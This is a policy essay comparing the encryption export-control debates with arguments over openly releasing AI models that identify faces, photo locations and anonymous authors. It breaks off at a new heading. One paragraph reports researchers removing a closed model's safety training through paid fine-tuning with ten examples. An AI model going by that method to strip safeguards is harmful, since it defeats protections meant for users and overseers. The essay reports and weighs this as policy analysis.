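The evidence of harm to particular companies is firmer. In 1998 a presidential advisory committee, quoted by Jarvis and Martin, found a "palpable" commercial effect. Business customers would not buy a product without encryption. Some American companies had begun arranging for foreign partners to add encryption to their software, and suppliers in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel had benefited. This supports the Software Publishers Association's prediction about lost customers. Walker's larger fear, that foreigners would secure the new networks, did not come true. American browsers led the market even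 when the versions sold abroad had weak keys.

### Current disputes

Governments still ask for access. In January 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into customers' online backups, including those encrypted so that Apple could not read them. Apple withdrew that kind of backup from British customers the next month. The US director of national intelligence announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October newspapers reported a second order, limited to British users. Lawyers at the hearing described by net.wars warned that Canada and Australia could make similar demands under their own laws. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging companies to scan for child abuse material. End-to-end encrypted messages would have to be scanned on the user's phone before encryption, so the police would need no stored keys. Critics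 replied that a phone that scans its owner's messages is no longer private, however good the encryption. In November 2025 the EU's member governments dropped compulsory scanning from their joint position but kept a voluntary version. They still had to negotiate a final law with the European Parliament in 2026.

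## Three positions today on releasing models that can identify people

People argue about open-weight models and about face recognition, but mostly in separate debates. Those who write about open weights tend to worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons and competition with China. Those who write about face recognition tend to worry about the police and about companies that sell searches, and they seldom discuss who can download the underlying model. Between them, they support three positions on models that can identify people:

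1. Developers should be free to release the models openly, as programmers are with encryption.
2. Developers or governments should hold some of the models back.
3. Governments should leave the models alone and regulate the data that goes with them and the uses people make of them.

### The NTIA report of 2024

The US government came closest to choosing a position in a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy. President Biden had ordered the report the previous October, and NTIA then asked for public comments on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model. Alan Davidson, who headed NTIA at the time, had criticized the encryption export controls before Congress in the 1990s.

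NTIA advised the government to monitor risks but not to restrict open weights immediately, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Monitoring would involve standards, audits and disclosures, some of which the government might make compulsory. This advice was provisional. Dahlgren quotes NTIA's admission that it was "too difficult to conclude" whether open models added more risk than benefit.

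The advice hardly applies to face matching. Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The face-recognition models that Buchodi found in the app for Meta's glasses totaled about 100 megabytes. At one byte per parameter, that is about 100 million parameters, at most a hundredth of the order's minimum. A model that can work out where a photograph was taken might be large enough, but the order was mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

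By 2026 the focus of the argument over open weights had shifted to China. In July, Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the American and Chinese governments had both signaled plans to restrict such models. That month 77 firms signed a letter defending open-weight models, according to PPC Land. The signatories included GitHub, Mozilla and SpaceX, but not Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models. In the letter, posted on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026), the firms compare open weights to open-source software, which American companies and federal agencies have relied on for decades.

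### The case for open release

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of a Washington think tank, urged officials in its comments to NTIA to learn from the encryption debates and leave open models unrestricted. It said restrictions would be "ultimately ineffective at addressing risk" and would also slow innovation and reduce competition.

The prediction of failure is based on weights being a computer file. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) contrasts them with quantum computers, which need bulky refrigerators and shielding that governments can trace. Weights are "infinitely replicable at nearly zero marginal cost", and people around the world already have copies.

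A hospital trying to identify an unconscious patient would obey a rule against using such a file, but a stalker would look for a copy on a forum. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects people who lose access to open models to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules. The authorities would then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk might not fall. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, also argues that poorer countries would lose the most, because few of them can train large models.

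Gomes adds that closed models can also be tampered with. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own paid retraining service to undo the safety training of one of its closed models, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. OpenAI could at least have noticed this and closed the account.

Gomes does not favor unconditional release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes building checks into AI chips so that regulators could verify how people train and run the most capable models. These checks would do little about face matching, because face-matching models are small enough to run on an ordinary phone.

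*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether limiting access to one company's model controls a capability or only "who can use it easily". Its example is Claude Mythos, a model very good at finding security flaws, which Anthropic limited to a small number of organizations in April 2026. Within weeks, two security firms got comparable results on the same software with older open models. Likewise, if a company withheld a good face-matching model, others might get similar results without it.

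R Street treats control over who can easily use something as a failure. Officials in the 1990s wanted that kind of control over encryption.

David Scalzo, an early investor in Clearview AI, put the argument from futility more bluntly. Clearview copied billions of photographs from the internet and sells police a way to search them by face. When the journalist Kashmir Hill suggested that this would end anonymity, Scalzo replied that it might lead to "a dystopian future or something, but you can't ban it", according to Reason's *Is Facial Recognition a Useful Public Safety Tool or Something Sinister?* Clearview's system is closed, so the argument that nobody can stop a technology is not by itself a reason to give it to everyone.

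The argument about power does favor open release. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes it in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Zuckerberg thinks the same holds for AI in general, and that it "would be a mistake to restrict" open-source models. Someone could extend the argument to identification by saying that the police and a few large companies can already put names to faces, so the public should be able to as well. Zuckerberg doesn't do so. He names government surveillance as a danger but does not discuss private people identifying strangers.

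Mike Masnick agrees with Zuckerberg about open models but trusts Zuckerberg with them less than anyone else. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Masnick points out that Zuckerberg began to see concentrated power as dangerous at about the time Meta fell behind in AI. Fortune (2025) had earlier quoted Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

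The last argument for open release is closest to the original case for encryption. Someone who runs a model at home does not have to show their questions to anyone. For this reason, the Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents under authoritarian governments, welcomed new open-weight models from Meta and Nvidia in August 2026. Suppose an exiled journalist wants to know whether a photograph of her garden reveals where she lives. If she uses a closed service, she has to upload the photograph to a company that may keep it or hand it over. With a model on her own laptop, she can check the photograph before deciding whether to post it.

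HRF acknowledges that the best open models need expensive hardware, so many dissidents would have to use them through a company that promises not to look at their data. It tells readers that relying on such a promise is not the same as running the model on their own device.

### David Brin and mutual watching

The writer and scientist David Brin gave a different reason to put identification tools in everyone's hands. The cypherpunks wanted ordinary people to be able to hide from the powerful, but Brin (1998) argued in *The Transparent Society* that hiding would not work and that people should be able to watch the powerful in return.

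The first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two future cities with cameras on every lamppost. In the first city, only the police see the pictures. In the second, anyone can look through any camera, including those in police headquarters. A woman walking home at night can check around the next corner, and an officer arresting a shoplifter is careful because strangers may be watching. Brin wrote that others wanted to protect citizens with "masks and shields", but he preferred "the image of a light saber". He thought the cameras would come whatever laws people passed, so the only real choice was who could look through them.

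Brin also foresaw the question of whether anyone should be able to have software search a crowd for a particular face. He thought this might bring many fugitives to justice, but wondered whether anybody would be anonymous in a crowd again. People might start wearing masks, or run their own searches to find out who was watching them. He did not say which he expected.

He used the example of a restaurant to explain why mutual watching would protect privacy. Diners rarely stare at one another, partly because other people would catch them. If the law required paper screens between the tables, a voyeur could poke a hole in one and stare without being seen.

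This analogy makes it hard to use Brin's argument to support open weights. A man who runs a face-matching model on his own computer is behind the paper screen. The woman whose photograph he searches for has no way to find out, so she cannot embarrass or report him. The privacy that HRF values in running a model at home removes the deterrent Brin was counting on.

Open weights also provide only part of what Brin's second city needs. Its residents share the cameras, and for face recognition they would also need to share the reference database. Police can compare a stranger's face with mugshots and driver's license photographs that the public cannot search, so activists who want to identify officers have had to collect pictures themselves. According to Slashdot's *Activists Turn Facial Recognition Tools Against the Police*, which summarizes a *New York Times* report, a project called OpenOversight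 asks people to upload photographs of officers and match them to names or badge numbers. Andrew Maximov, a technologist from Belarus, posted a video showing how face recognition could digitally remove police officers' masks.

The best-known objection to Brin came from Bruce Schneier, one of the eleven specialists who had written against key recovery in 1997. In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, Schneier (2008) argued that an exchange of information is fair only between equals. Information is more useful to people who already have power, so sharing it equally can widen the gap in power. A police officer who learns your name can search databases and start a file on you, but you gain no comparable power by learning the officer's name.

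Schneier concluded that openness does good when it applies to the government and harm when it applies to ordinary people. He gave the example of Erik Crespo, a seventeen-year-old arrested over a shooting in 2005, who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. A detective swore that the interrogation had never happened. After the defense produced the recording, prosecutors cut their offer from 15 years to seven and charged the detective with perjury. Brin answers on his transparency page that ordinary people can't be exempt from openness. In an interview after the Snowden disclosures, he said that nobody could expect to conceal information from elites, "but we can, and should, look at them."

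### The case for limiting release

People who oppose open release can accept everything Zimmermann said about encryption, because they think identification is a different kind of act. Encryption hides what two people say from everyone else, and both of them have chosen to use it. A person who runs a face search makes the choice alone and exposes someone who never agreed to it and probably does not know.

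*Face Recognition in the Hands of Stalkers, Harassers, and Vigilantes*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes the harm that private use of face recognition can do. POGO had mostly warned about police use, but became worried about private use when a website called PimEyes began selling face searches for $30 a month. Men had already used FindFace, a similar Russian app, to identify and stalk sex workers and actresses in adult films. In 2019 a Chinese programmer claimed to have identified 100,000 women on adult websites so that men could check whether their girlfriends were among them. POGO also lists people who might want to stay anonymous for a while, such as union organizers, members of Alcoholics Anonymous, and women hiding from a violent former partner. When critics warned about stalking, PimEyes replied that its privacy policy did not allow it.

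Face search errors also harm people who never chose to use the software, whereas a failure in an encryption program harms its users. After the Easter bombings of 2019, the Sri Lankan authorities put an American college student on a public list of suspects because of a false match, and she received death threats. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025), a system on trial at a Berlin railway station wrongly flagged about one person in 200 as wanted, or 600 people a day. If thousands of amateur detectives used software with the same error rate, they would make many more false accusations, with no police officer to check them.

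Zuckerberg's thought experiment about lawyers does not resolve this problem. In a lawsuit, each side can use its lawyer against the other. If a stranger uses an app to identify a woman on a train, she gains nothing from having the same app, because she has no reason to look him up until it is too late.

Another reason to wait is that a developer can't recall the weights after release. Holding back a harmless model for a year deprives the public of a year of its benefits, while releasing a harmful one exposes the public to it permanently. Someone who is equally unsure about both outcomes should therefore prefer to wait, unless the year's benefits are very large. This argument also counts against NTIA's advice to release now and monitor the risks. If a government learns through monitoring that it should not have allowed a model, it can stop the next release but can't undo the last one.

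Developers can limit a model's release without keeping it secret. In 2022, Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, gave the name "structured access" to arrangements in which developers keep the weights and let people use the model under conditions. For example, a developer might let a charity search for missing children but refuse face searches to other customers. In staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong.

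People who favor limits on AI models usually want to limit only some models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities are a public good" and that his company never sought a ban, according to SiliconANGLE. In August 2026, an article in Tech Policy Press argued that the American government should include open-weight models in its reviews of AI risk. The government had left them out partly because Nvidia and other companies had campaigned against a ban on Chinese models, a much stronger step than reviewing models before release. The article argued that the campaign had "overshot its mark".

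These proposals may or may not cover a model that identifies people, depending on how they define a dangerous capability. According to Dahlgren, people who want limits mostly fear that open models will help someone find security flaws or make chemical and biological weapons. A stalker with a face-matching model endangers one person at a time, and officials reviewing models for national security risks could easily overlook that danger.

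### The case for regulating data and use

POGO and AlgorithmWatch object mainly to the databases that make face searches possible, and neither asks developers to withhold a model. POGO explains that only governments used to have large collections of labeled faces. Companies then built their own by scraping, which means using software to copy pictures from websites in bulk, usually against the websites' rules. A government could therefore restrict these collections and let anyone have the model.

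Zuckerberg recommends the same approach for biological weapons. He expects dangerous physical materials to be easier for governments to control than the spread of knowledge, so he thinks they should concentrate on the materials. A reference database is easier to copy than a virus sample, but assembling one is still much harder than downloading a face-matching model.

The European Union has written this idea into law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. "Untargeted" means gathering everyone's picture without looking for anyone in particular. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban does not prevent anyone from publishing a model that compares two faces. AlgorithmWatch cites the ban in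 opposing a German plan to match photographs of asylum seekers with pictures on the internet, so the rule can restrain governments as well as companies.

Illinois acted much earlier. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies and individuals to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, a voiceprint or a fingerprint. The law lets people sue for $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. A company that carelessly scanned the faces of 10,000 residents without consent could owe $10 million. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case about its software for tagging friends in photographs. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face data of more than a billion people.

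The most important test of these laws has been the litigation against Clearview AI. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the company in Illinois in 2020, and they settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed never again to offer its database to most private businesses and individuals in the United States, and to stop serving the Illinois police for five years. In 2025, a judge approved a separate settlement that gave a claim to 23 percent of the company's value to people whose pictures it had copied.

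Clearview has had less trouble in Europe than the fines suggest. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024. The company has no office in the EU and called the Dutch fine unenforceable. Britain's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million, but a tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because the company's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies. A higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that British data law did apply to Clearview.

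The American settlement with Clearview is the best evidence for the third position, because it took a powerful search tool away from most private customers without restricting any model. But in October 2025 AlgorithmWatch still listed PimEyes among the firms making money from scraped faces. Clearview also had an address, investors and lawyers. A man who scrapes a few thousand profiles from his own town and runs an open model at home would be harder to find than either company, and his victims could sue him under the Illinois law only if they knew what he had done.

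POGO would extend the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill that aimed to stop companies from selling improperly obtained data to government agencies. Its version would also stop them from selling such data, or at least face data, to private buyers. It would allow an exception where the person in the pictures has agreed, such as when a woman wants to find intimate photographs that a former boyfriend posted. POGO does not want to ban all scraping, which journalists and researchers also use.

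Others would regulate conduct more broadly. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a blog post replying to Zuckerberg's essay, rejects the choice between a few powerful owners and release to everyone. Governments could also regulate high-risk uses, make companies liable for harm and enforce existing privacy law. Stout would leave open weights alone and rely on the companies that provide access to models, because they can see what their customers do. That would work for a face-search website but not for a model that someone runs at home.

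In the 1990s, Representative Goodlatte proposed something similar in his bill to lift the export controls on encryption. Encryption would have stayed legal, but deliberately using it to hide evidence of a federal felony would have been a separate crime, with up to five years in prison for a first offense. The idea is now outdated, since almost every criminal with a phone uses encryption without thinking about it. A law against stalking with a face-matching model is less likely to become outdated because it punishes an act that is harmful in itself, but the police would first have to learn that the stalking had happened.

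The third position is weakest where the data is already widely available. The Illinois law covers faces and voices but excludes writing samples, so it does not protect a nurse whose anonymous posts identify her. When a model has learned what streets look like from millions of pictures, there is no database to restrict. Regulators could still punish what people do with the results.

### Where the civil-liberties groups stand

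Some of the groups that opposed encryption controls now support open AI models and oppose face recognition. In a letter hosted by the ACLU (2024), civil-rights and technology groups asked NTIA to recognize the benefits of openness, arguing that it helps outsiders examine models that affect people's civil rights. New America's Open Technology Institute (2024), which published Kehl and colleagues' history of the encryption debates, told NTIA that policy should encourage a strong open-source AI ecosystem.

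The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which fought the Clipper chip, has been just as critical of the government's recent AI policy. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026), writing for EFF, called that policy "haphazard at best" six days after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models. EFF wants to ban government use of face recognition. It said in 2021 that it does not support a ban on private use and would instead require companies to get each person's consent.

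Younger groups combine the same views. Fight for the Future, which campaigns to ban face recognition, said that Zuckerberg was right about open-source AI, according to Techdirt. In the newsletter where it welcomed the new open-weight models, HRF also condemned a Chinese police database that used face recognition to track foreigners and held nearly 12,000 entries, some of them for journalists. HRF did not discuss whether releasing such models could make this kind of tracking easier.

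Brin described a similar pattern in 1998, when he complained that if privacy conflicts with accountability, people demand "the former for themselves and the latter for everybody else." He noticed that the same organizations would fight to close one flow of information and then go to court to open another.

Schneier's principle is a good defense against that charge. A group that wants to reduce the power of governments over citizens can consistently support private encryption, open AI models and a ban on police face recognition. CPO Magazine reported that more than two dozen civil-liberties and consumer groups had petitioned for such a ban, which would limit the police rather than software.

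The principle doesn't help much when the person with power over a citizen is another citizen rather than a government. An open model run in private gives a violent husband the same protection from scrutiny that it gives a dissident. Groups that want both open models and protection from private face searches therefore need something like the third position, such as EFF's consent rule. But a consent rule is easiest to enforce against companies, and open release lets people search faces without going through a company.

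### Five disagreements

The three positions divide over five questions.

1. Whom does a released tool protect, and whom does it expose? Supporters of release think of the dissident who runs a model in private, and their opponents think of the person in the photograph.
2. How much does open release add to what people can already do? If a stalker can buy a face search for $30, publishing another model may change little. It may change more for photographs and anonymous accounts.
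3. Can anyone prevent release, and at what cost? Stout and R Street think that limits would mostly hurt people who obey them. A supporter of limits could be content with keeping the tools out of casual use.
4. Is there a workable compromise between release and restriction? Structured access, staged release and checks built into chips are all candidates. Key escrow was the compromise of the 1990s, and it failed.
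5. Is publishing a model's weights protected speech? If it is, American courts might strike down a limit on release even if it would work and do more good than harm.

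## Whom the released tool protects and whom it exposes

Strong encryption greatly favors the person hiding something, because each bit added to a key doubles the attacker's work while adding almost none for the sender. Even if everybody has the best encryption and the best code-breaking software, senders can easily keep their messages secret. But this advantage comes from the arithmetic of keys, and faces and photographs may offer no similar protection.

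A model that recognizes faces is more like a code-breaking machine than like PGP. After its machine broke DES in 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation published the complete design so that others could copy it. This helped people who relied on encryption, because a bank that saw how weak DES was could switch to a longer key. Releasing a face-recognition model doesn't help the people it can identify in the same way, because a woman who learns that software can recognize her from an old school photograph can't change her face.

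### Cloaking a face

She can, however, alter her photographs before she posts them. Cloaking software changes the pixels so slightly that a picture looks the same to people, but a recognition model converts it into a very different list of numbers. Researchers at the University of Chicago released the best-known cloak, Fawkes, in 2020. If a company scrapes only cloaked pictures of her, its database will hold misleading numbers under her name. When a stranger later photographs her on a train, the recognition model should fail to match that picture to her.

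People had downloaded Fawkes more than 840,000 times by May 2022, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026). The tool's makers last updated it that month.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested Fawkes and a similar program, LowKey, on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. The researchers cloaked all of one person's "online" pictures, tested whether a model could recognize that person in uncloaked ones, and repeated this for 20 people. An older model failed 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people without cloaks. The researchers then trained the model on cloaked faces, which they could make because the cloaking programs were public. After that, it recognized cloaked people as well as anyone else.

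Someone collecting pictures could also wait for a better face model. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and, even after it was updated, failed against a face model published the following March. Once a company has copied a cloaked photograph, the person in it can't strengthen the cloak on that copy. The cloak has to defeat every new model the company tries for as long as the person's face stays recognizable.

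Encrypted messages have a similar weakness, since anyone who recorded DES traffic in 1990 can decrypt it today. But a sender can guard against later decryption by choosing a key much longer than current attacks can break, and nobody knows how to give a photograph comparable protection.

A single uncloaked picture can also undo the protection, and most people had pictures online before cloaks existed. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) report in *SoK* that Clearview once identified someone from a faint reflection in a mirror. Although they had made Fawkes themselves, they concluded that no existing tool gave strong, lasting protection.

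Newer cloaks score well. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) reports 97.9% protection in one test. But Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, reviewed thirteen other cloaks and found that researchers had usually tested them on the wrong kind of picture, either the whole photograph or a rough box around the face, shrunk to fit the model. Real systems instead find the face, line up its features with a template and crop away the rest.

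On three recent recognition models, a simple cloak protected 40.9% of photographs in the usual test but only 1.9% in a realistic one. Parlayıcı and colleagues' own, more elaborate cloak fell from 75.5% to 35.1%. When they redesigned both cloaks to allow for the cropping, protection in the realistic test rose to 47.3% for the simple cloak and 83.9% for the elaborate one.

Cloaks can therefore still protect a new photograph against current models. But a stronger cloak degrades the picture, whereas a longer encryption key doesn't degrade the message. In a realistic test on older models, the simple cloak protected about half a percent of photographs when it could change each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255, and about 91% when it could change each by up to 32, which makes the noise much easier to see.

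The person being watched has a better chance at the camera, because she can choose a disguise after the model is finished. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) tested one such disguise, painted patterns designed to confuse recognition software, in 1,120 photographs of 20 people. Few people would wear face paint to work, but a mask is easier, and American immigration agents regularly wear them.

### Hiding where a photograph was taken

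Defenders do better with location. Two groups have built systems that use AI to find and change the details that reveal where a photograph was taken. GeoShift, described in *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), edited a photograph of a tall ship in California to look Australian by changing the ship's name, the wording of two signs and the flag. GeoCloak, described in *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), works similarly but can also add faint noise to the picture. Both groups left out pictures dominated by famous landmarks.

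| Defense | What counts as success for the attacker | Without defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCloak | Right city, average of 11 attackers | 41.2% | 9.9% |
| GeoCloak | Right city, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.3% | 13.8% |
| GeoCloak | Right city, after a warning that the picture may be altered | 41.6% | 15.9% |
| GeoShift | Within 1 km, using Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% | 3.8% |

GeoCloak was built with Gemini 2.5 Pro and also held up against a newer model from the same company. That is encouraging, but it covers only one newer model, and a photograph may stay online for decades.

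Shi and colleagues explain that a weaker model can sometimes beat a stronger one here because the attacker has to find the true place among all the places on Earth, while the defender only has to make one wrong place look plausible. Of the three kinds of identification, this one gives the defender the advantage closest to encryption's, but it is much smaller. GeoCloak took a median of 8.3 minutes and 32 cents per photograph. Their attack cost 12 to 17 cents, so hiding a location can cost more than finding it.

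The attacking model can also detect the edits. In 65% of GeoShift's failures, it detected contradictions between clues and disregarded the false ones. Someone who posts ten pictures of her garden would need to give all ten the same false location. An edited picture is also no longer a true record, which hardly matters for a holiday snapshot but would ruin a photograph's value as evidence of a war crime.

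None of this helps with pictures that are already public. In 2019 a man found a Japanese singer's home with the help of reflections in her eyes in selfies she had posted, and he assaulted her. Old writing has the same problem. A nurse with an anonymous account can stop mentioning her dog, but she can't delete other people's copies of three years of her posts.

Open models help people defend themselves. On one set of photographs, Wu and colleagues cut correct guesses of the city from 24.1% to 7.4% using only open models, nearly as good as the 4.0% they got with Google's, so a user could run the whole system at home. The makers of face cloaks also need models they can download, to work out which pixels to change. But *Protego* (2025), which describes another cloak, says that people who run unwanted face searches typically use free models too, partly because cloud services such as Microsoft's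 now require approval. Open release helps both sides, and with faces the searcher can usually respond after the defender has acted.

### Third parties harmed by encryption

Encryption also affects people who do not use it. If a gang encrypts its calls and the police therefore never find out who killed a witness, the gang's privacy has harmed the witness's family. Some of the wiretaps that American agents cannot read surely concern crimes with victims, though nobody knows how many crimes went unsolved as a result.

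Face cloaks create the same conflict, as Wenger and colleagues acknowledge, because a wanted man can use one as easily as anyone else. A cloak can also make software mistake him for a particular stranger, whom the police might then arrest. A program like Fawkes is the true successor to PGP in this respect, and people who defend one should probably defend the other for the same reasons, despite the same harms.

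The two tools still cause harm in different ways. Encryption may help a killer avoid arrest, but it does not help him find his victim, whereas a face search can. So the claim that encryption shields people and identification exposes them is right about what the tools do but leaves out some of encryption's victims.

### Journalists and investigators

It also leaves out people whom identification tools help. In 2021, BBC journalists and the investigative group Bellingcat worked out where soldiers had filmed the killing of unarmed men in Tigray, a region of Ethiopia. Working by hand, they matched the landscape in the videos to a cliff near the town of Mahbere Dego. Ethiopia's government replied that social media posts were not evidence, but anyone could compare the videos with satellite pictures of the cliff, so readers did not have to trust the journalists. An AI model could suggest places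 to check, and its mistakes would do little harm if journalists checked its suggestions before publishing.

Journalists have used face matching too. In 2023 Michael Colborne, a journalist at Bellingcat, ran old pictures of Daniela Klette through the face-search website PimEyes. Klette, a former member of the German terrorist group Red Army Faction, had been in hiding for about thirty years. Colborne soon found recent pictures that appeared to show her at a capoeira club in Berlin, and the police arrested her there in February 2024. They said they had acted on a separate tip. Later that year, German ministers proposed letting the police run such searches themselves, and Colborne's search became an argument for the change.

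### Activists who identify officers

During the protests of 2020, police officers in Portland, Oregon, covered their names. In response, a local programmer, Christopher Howell, built a face-matching tool from pictures of officers he had found in the news and on social media. The mayor called it creepy, but a lawyer for the city said Portland's new restrictions on face recognition would not apply to individuals.

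The largest recent effort is ICE List, a website that names employees of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and other American immigration agents. Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist living in the Netherlands, founded it in June 2025. According to Biometric Update, a trade news site, if at least 35% of a masked agent's face is visible, software generates the rest, and volunteers run the result through search tools such as PimEyes.

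Skinner admits that about 60% of these identifications are wrong. The software has to generate the hidden part of the face, and the search may then find someone who resembles the generated face. Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To 'Identify' ICE Officers* calls the idea that 35% of a face is enough a "non-starter". Some of the people wrongly identified may have nothing to do with ICE.

AI also produced only a small part of the list. The Catalan newspaper Ara credits Skinner with exposing about a hundred agents with AI. According to the news outlet Migrant Insider, the site already had the names of 2,000 immigration personnel in January 2026, when leaked staff records more than tripled the total. The leak came from a disaffected government employee and identified far more agents than face matching had.

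Officials nevertheless took the threat from face matching seriously. The Department of Homeland Security issued a statement against ICE List. The site is legal under American law, but a spokesperson for Senator Marsha Blackburn said the senator opposed the public's use of face recognition to identify ICE officials and supported its use by the police, according to an article on Yahoo. When states such as New York tried to make immigration agents show their faces, the Trump administration went to court to stop them, citing a face-recognition project that was supposed to identify agents. But Park (2026) says in *States Try to Unmask ICE Agents. Feds Are Fighting Back* that the project was political art and could not reliably identify anyone.

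### When the state has the tool too

Immigration agents have a much better tool, a phone app called Mobile Fortify that scans a face and searches several government databases for it. They used it in Minnesota in early 2026, during an operation that the city of Minneapolis says led to 4,000 arrests. In the opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) say the app played an "integral role", though the arrest total does not show how many arrests depended on it. ICE also planned to give a similar app to more than 1,200 local police departments in 32 states, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026).

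Suppose an agent and a protester photograph each other, and both have the same face-matching model. The agent has far better records to search and may also be wearing a mask. If the agent's software misidentifies the protester, the agent can still detain them while someone checks the match. A wrong match by the protester's software may lead to threats against a stranger, and the agent remains unidentified. The government can also go to court over who has to show their face.

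A supporter of open release could reply that the government already has all these advantages. By 2021 the FBI could search photographs of nearly 200 million Americans, so withholding a model from the public would take nothing away from the FBI and would leave protesters with even less. This reply is good where the authorities can already buy excellent software, but much weaker where a government has everyone's identity photographs and no good way to search them. A free model would give that government the search tool it lacks, while its citizens would still have no database of officials.

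Activists who want to identify officials often need records more than they need models. Los Angeles gave a journalist the headshots of more than 9,000 police officers in response to a public records request, then sued to get them back because some of the officers worked undercover. The city gave up in 2024 and agreed to pay $300,000 in legal fees. The next year, an artist put a tool online that searches the pictures by face. The hard part was getting the photographs, and public records law could provide officials' photographs again without releasing anyone else's.

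### How far the liberty argument carries over

Zimmermann argued that people should be able to keep their own affairs private without asking anyone's permission. That argument applies equally to someone who runs a model on her own photographs to check what they reveal, cloak her face or change a street sign. She is both the user and the subject, so nobody else has to agree. A rule that forced her to send the pictures to an approved company would recreate much of what Zimmermann disliked about the Clipper chip.

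His other hope was that widely available encryption would restrain governments. Identification tools can also restrain them somewhat when journalists use the tools to investigate a massacre, or when citizens identify an officer who hides his name while using force. Both cases involve public acts by people with power over others. But nobody can publish weights that recognize only officers, and when the software is wrong, it may name someone who isn't an officer.

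Zimmermann's objection to mass surveillance counts against release when the target is a private person who has not agreed to the search. POGO reports that anti-abortion campaigners have long tracked patients by their license plates. With a face-matching model, they could also identify a patient who arrived without a car. A stranger can now watch her as easily and secretly as Zimmermann feared the government would watch email users, and it makes little difference to her that the stranger is not the government.

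By this reasoning, the case for open release is strongest for models that locate photographs, because investigators can check the answers against maps and people can partly protect new pictures. The case is weaker for face matching, because the cloaks people add to their photos to block it tend to fail with time, and governments hold the best databases. It is weakest for models that link anonymous accounts to real names. These could help a journalist expose a paid propagandist, but the people they most endanger include the dissidents for whom Zimmermann wrote PGP.

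## What open release adds to what people can already do

Stephen Walker's test purchases in 1993 showed that foreigners could already get strong encryption. A supporter of open release can similarly argue that the tools for identifying people are already available.

The argument that open release adds little to what people can already do mostly holds for identifying faces. It fails for identifying who runs an anonymous account if open models are compared with the tools of five years ago, because AI now does for a few dollars what used to take an investigator hours. But anyone can also rent a closed model that does this. How much an open release adds therefore depends heavily on how well the closed services police their customers. Those services rarely refuse requests to identify who wrote a piece of text.

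### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known method for judging such claims. Its 25 authors include Kevin Bankston, who co-wrote the history of the encryption debates with Kehl and Wilson, and Arvind Narayanan, who showed in 2008 how to identify people in a set of supposedly anonymous film ratings.

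They define marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models create, compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. An assessment has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of the harm already happens without open models.
3. List the technical and legal defenses that already exist.
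4. Look for evidence that open models make the harm worse, given those risks and defenses.
5. Ask how easily new defenses could deal with the increase.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little marginal risk of hacking, because hackers had used automated tools to find software flaws for years and defenders could use the same tools to fix them. Models have since become far better at finding flaws, so this judgment may no longer hold. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images considerable and saw no good defense. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but an open image model lets someone with no skill produce them of a particular woman on a laptop.

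They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. None of the seven was about identifying people.

The framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover how the added risk compares with the benefits, what is lost by withholding a model, or dangers nobody has thought of.

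Comparing each release with what people can already do also favors latecomers. If ten companies release similar models one after another, the tenth can truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing to the other nine, even if the ten together have changed a great deal. A government that assesses one release at a time could approve all of them. The first face recognition models were openly released years ago, so a new one would be compared with those.

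### Linking accounts to people

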